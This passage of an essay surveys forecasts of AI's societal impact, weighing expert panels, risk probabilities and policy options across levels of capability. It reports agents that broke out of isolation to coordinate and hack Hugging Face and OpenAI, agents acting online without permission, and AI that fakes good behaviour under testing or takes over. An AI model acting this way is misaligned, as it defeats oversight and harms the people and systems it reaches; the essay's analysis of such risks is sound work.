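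Raising all the panel's answers on the scale to compensate for such underestimates would be too simple, because the scale measures AI's effects on society, which have so far been much less surprising than its test scores. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did, but still gave it a slightly lower average level. Although models improved enormously between the two surveys, the experts who answered both raised their average by only a fifth of a level. If better forecasts of test scores shifted answers by the same amount, they would add a few percentage points to the chance of a 9. They would matter more for someone whose main doubt was whether AI could do the work at all.

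The second survey also took place before the mathematical discoveries and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the panel's views may have changed since.

The panel's forecasts of social effects can't be checked yet. In 2025, the median expert predicted that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Superforecasters expected 8% of those trips to be driverless. If these predictions also prove much too low, the case for raising the panel's probabilities of a 9 or a 10 will be stronger.

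## How the dangers differ by level

The larger AI's impact, the more extreme its good and bad outcomes could be. Silver shows this in a chart that divides each level of his scale into outcomes from very good to very bad. At level 10, he expects one extreme or the other, with about even odds.

thezvi thinks Silver is too pessimistic about the lower levels and too optimistic about the top one. He gives at least a 90% chance that AI would do substantial good at level 7, and at least a 70% chance that it would reach the best end of the chart at level 8. His only worry about an 8 is that AI might enable some highly disruptive technology against which nobody has a defence. He finds Silver's odds for level 9 reasonable.

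He thinks the odds are against humanity at level 10. Whenever he imagines people surviving a 10, at least one thing, and usually several, has to go much better than he expects. Much of his remaining hope is that he is wrong about something important.

These odds are personal judgements, and people who expect a larger impact aren't always more worried. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Of the three groups, the public expected the smallest impact.

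### If AI disappoints

Investors would bear the most obvious cost of a fizzle, because they would own data centres that earned too little to repay their debts. Lenders and pension savers could lose money too. Otherwise, Aaronson and Barak expect AI to have limited effects on society, both good and bad.

However, criminals would still have today's models. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

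Even $70 billion is below the recent trend. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The difference between the two scenarios is therefore a better measure than either total of the effect the experts expect from better AI.

### Misuse and power at levels 8 and 9

At levels 8 and 9, the main dangers come from people who use AI for their own ends. Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia includes surveillance, job losses and, less obviously, the loss of a check on rulers. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that enforced its orders with obedient machines would not face such refusals, so making AI more obedient would only make that government stronger.

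Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert on the institute's panel expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than sudden catastrophes. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation as well as new wealth. A 9 could therefore be very good for later generations but bad for many who live through it.

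Slow adoption protects people from only some of these harms. A company may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and say the danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

They are fairly optimistic about defenders. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but companies used them to repair their own systems. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies often lack the staff to do this, so the same AI could be much more dangerous for them.

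### Losing control at level 10

At level 10, AI could cause a disaster that nobody intended. Aaronson and Barak named their Paperclipalypse scenario after a thought experiment about an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which uses up everything humans need to live. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the goal need not be so simple. He argued that an AI system could have a thousand goals, most of them easy to achieve, and still destroy humanity if a few required unlimited resources.

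Barak replied that even a very intelligent AI system could not predict the distant future, so it would have a reason to preserve humans in case they proved useful. People protect endangered species partly for the same reason. But people have also wiped out many species, and the species they protect do not get to decide their own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision.

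Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story because a system has to succeed at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. This is less reassuring if an AI system can tell when people are testing it and behave well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI systems to look for signs of it.

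Testing might not prevent the outcome thezvi most expects, in which competition pushes people to hand over one decision after another to AI. Even if every system passed its tests and did exactly what its owner wanted, people could still end up with no power.

### Do arguments for safety deny a 10?

thezvi claims that most serious arguments for expecting AI to turn out fine are really arguments that it won't reach level 10. He would like people to say so openly, for example by saying that they expect an 8 but would be very worried about anything higher.

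Several well-known arguments fit his description. Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity is a reason to doubt that AI could become generally superior to humans, but it gives little reason to think such an AI would be safe. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI will exceed human intelligence at some point. Both arguments are about whether a 10 is possible.

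In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) nearly makes the statement thezvi asks for. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants as many people as possible to have access to AI, but he would change his mind if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

Other arguments for expecting a good outcome apply even at a 10. Pinker's other point, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a chess program. Barak's point about preserving humans also assumes very powerful AI.

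Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist who debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, has a detailed plan for surviving a 10. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Kaplan puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%. He thinks it would fall below 1% if millions of people had their own superintelligent systems, and below 0.01% if those systems checked one another's work in networks. Shapira doubts that peaceful systems would survive alongside one that tried to conquer everything. Nobody has tested such a network, so 0.01% is far too precise.

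Some people would call a 10 good even if humans did not survive it. In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post, Isaac Grosof wrote that he cares whether future beings have interesting and joyful lives, not whether they are human. thezvi puts such arguments first on his list of reasons people give for not worrying about a 10.

His claim seems right about many of the best-known sceptics, but he did not count the arguments, and those who accept a 10 are not all foolish. Denying that a 10 will happen is also a good argument for safety if the denial is well supported, though any doubt about the denial limits how confident one can be in that safety. Someone who is 95% sure that AI won't reach 10 and accepts Silver's even odds should still see a 2.5% chance of a very bad outcome.

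### Catastrophe without a 10

Nuclear weapons show that a technology can threaten humanity without being intelligent or replacing humans as the dominant species. Silver puts them at 9 for that reason. AI could add to the nuclear danger if armed forces relied on it to detect attacks or choose targets. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern but leave it out of their essay, so their reassurances do not cover it.

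The incidents of 2026 showed that developers can lose control of AI systems well below level 10. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to coordinate, and they also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

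WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that within about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the July agents failed during testing, before anyone gave them important responsibilities. But testing protects people only if developers notice the failure before the system can do serious damage. People did regain control, and none of this was close to a global catastrophe.

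The institute's panel expects much worse. The June survey asked for the chance, by the end of 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If one happens, experts think there is an even chance it will be by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then.

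Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and none of these requires superintelligence.

The panel also considered a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes one. It also includes September forecasts by four leading AI models, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

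| By the end of | Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Experts, overall | Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, so the 0.08% best indicates how likely the experts think a global catastrophe is from AI well below level 10. The figures for later years may also include the danger from level 10 AI, since AI that improves slowly until 2030 could still reach that level afterwards. The experts evidently think that AI at lower levels can cause a serious disaster, but that one large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people is much more likely if AI becomes far more capable.

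The 2% for 2050 is surprisingly low, given that the same panel put the chance of a 10 by 2040 at 11% on average. With Silver's even odds, that 11% would imply a 5.5% chance of a very bad outcome ten years earlier. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because a few very high answers can raise an average without changing the median. A very bad outcome could also be one in which people lose control of the future without dying in large numbers. Or the experts may be more optimistic about a 10 than Silver is.

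A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced much more alarming figures. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study's 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina.

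Even with that lower threshold, the results are hard to believe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The true figure would be lower because the risks overlap. But the institute's experts gave only about a 16% chance that AI would cause even the smaller kind of harm event by 2031.

Narayanan and Kapoor think all of these numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has past cases or a reliable theory for human extinction by AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, many times what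 the panel's figures imply.

Their criticism applies most strongly to the exact probabilities. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is probably more reliable, because an expert who habitually gives high or low numbers will do so in both scenarios. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that we might also learn something about the larger risks from smaller, observable losses.

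### What each outcome calls for

Aaronson and Barak think the right regulation depends heavily on which of their worlds is coming.

| World | What regulation should do |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Little, because it hardly matters |
| Futurama | Spread power through antitrust law and open science, and require trials before mass release, as for drugs |
| Singularia | Nothing, except perhaps speed AI up |
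| Paperclipalypse | Stop development everywhere, by military force if necessary |

They add that ordinary rules would delay Paperclipalypse by a few years at most, which might be a reason to concentrate on the other worlds. But the delay could be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control AI. Governments also can't treat Singularia and Paperclipalypse separately, because they might not know which one they were heading for until it was too late to change course.

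*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. However, Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that enforcing strict limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business.

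Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its source. They want governments to help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their systems, and to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. They also favour stronger safety nets for people who lose their jobs.

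They doubt that governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands. Although nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. If most systems depended on one approved model, a flaw in it could also affect them all at once.

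This is a better argument against containing existing capabilities than against slowing the development of new ones. The most advanced models still need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find, even if much smaller data centres can match last year's results. Watching the largest sites would become less useful if a cheaper method made them unnecessary.

People can also agree on policies even if they disagree about how large AI's impact will be. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is so unusual, it is especially important not to slow down defenders while attackers improve.

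Governments may act before the experts agree. The institute's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both.

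### Preparing for the wrong level

Cheap measures make sense even if nobody knows which level AI will reach. Suppose a measure would certainly prevent a disaster and cost 5% as much as the disaster would. Someone who puts the chance of the disaster at 10% should support it, but someone who puts it at 2% should not. If the measure cost only 0.1% as much, both should support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, more technical experts in government and a duty to report incidents. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that regulators could interpret the Act so narrowly that incidents like the one at Hugging Face go unreported.

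*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should act now to build up their ability to oversee AI. The argument assumes only that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that what it could do is very uncertain.

Such measures would help least against a 10. An early warning is useful only if people can still act on it, and better security might not stop a system far cleverer than the people defending against it. But many dangers could arrive before AI reaches that level, and governments often neglect even cheap precautions.

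AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. At $2 per person, preparing the whole world would cost about $16 billion a year and would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every three centuries. Most governments did not prepare, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation.

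The hardest choices are about measures that help at one level and do harm at another. If governments let only a few closely supervised companies build advanced AI and it turned out to be an 8, they would have concentrated power and denied people useful tools for nothing. But if AI turned out to be a 10, encouraging everyone to share powerful models might have made it impossible to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously while staying ready to change course. But governments can lift a restriction more easily than they can recall a model that people have already copied. For example, the United States once restricted exports of encryption software. The restrictions did some harm while they lasted, but the government later dropped them, and encryption became the basis of online banking.
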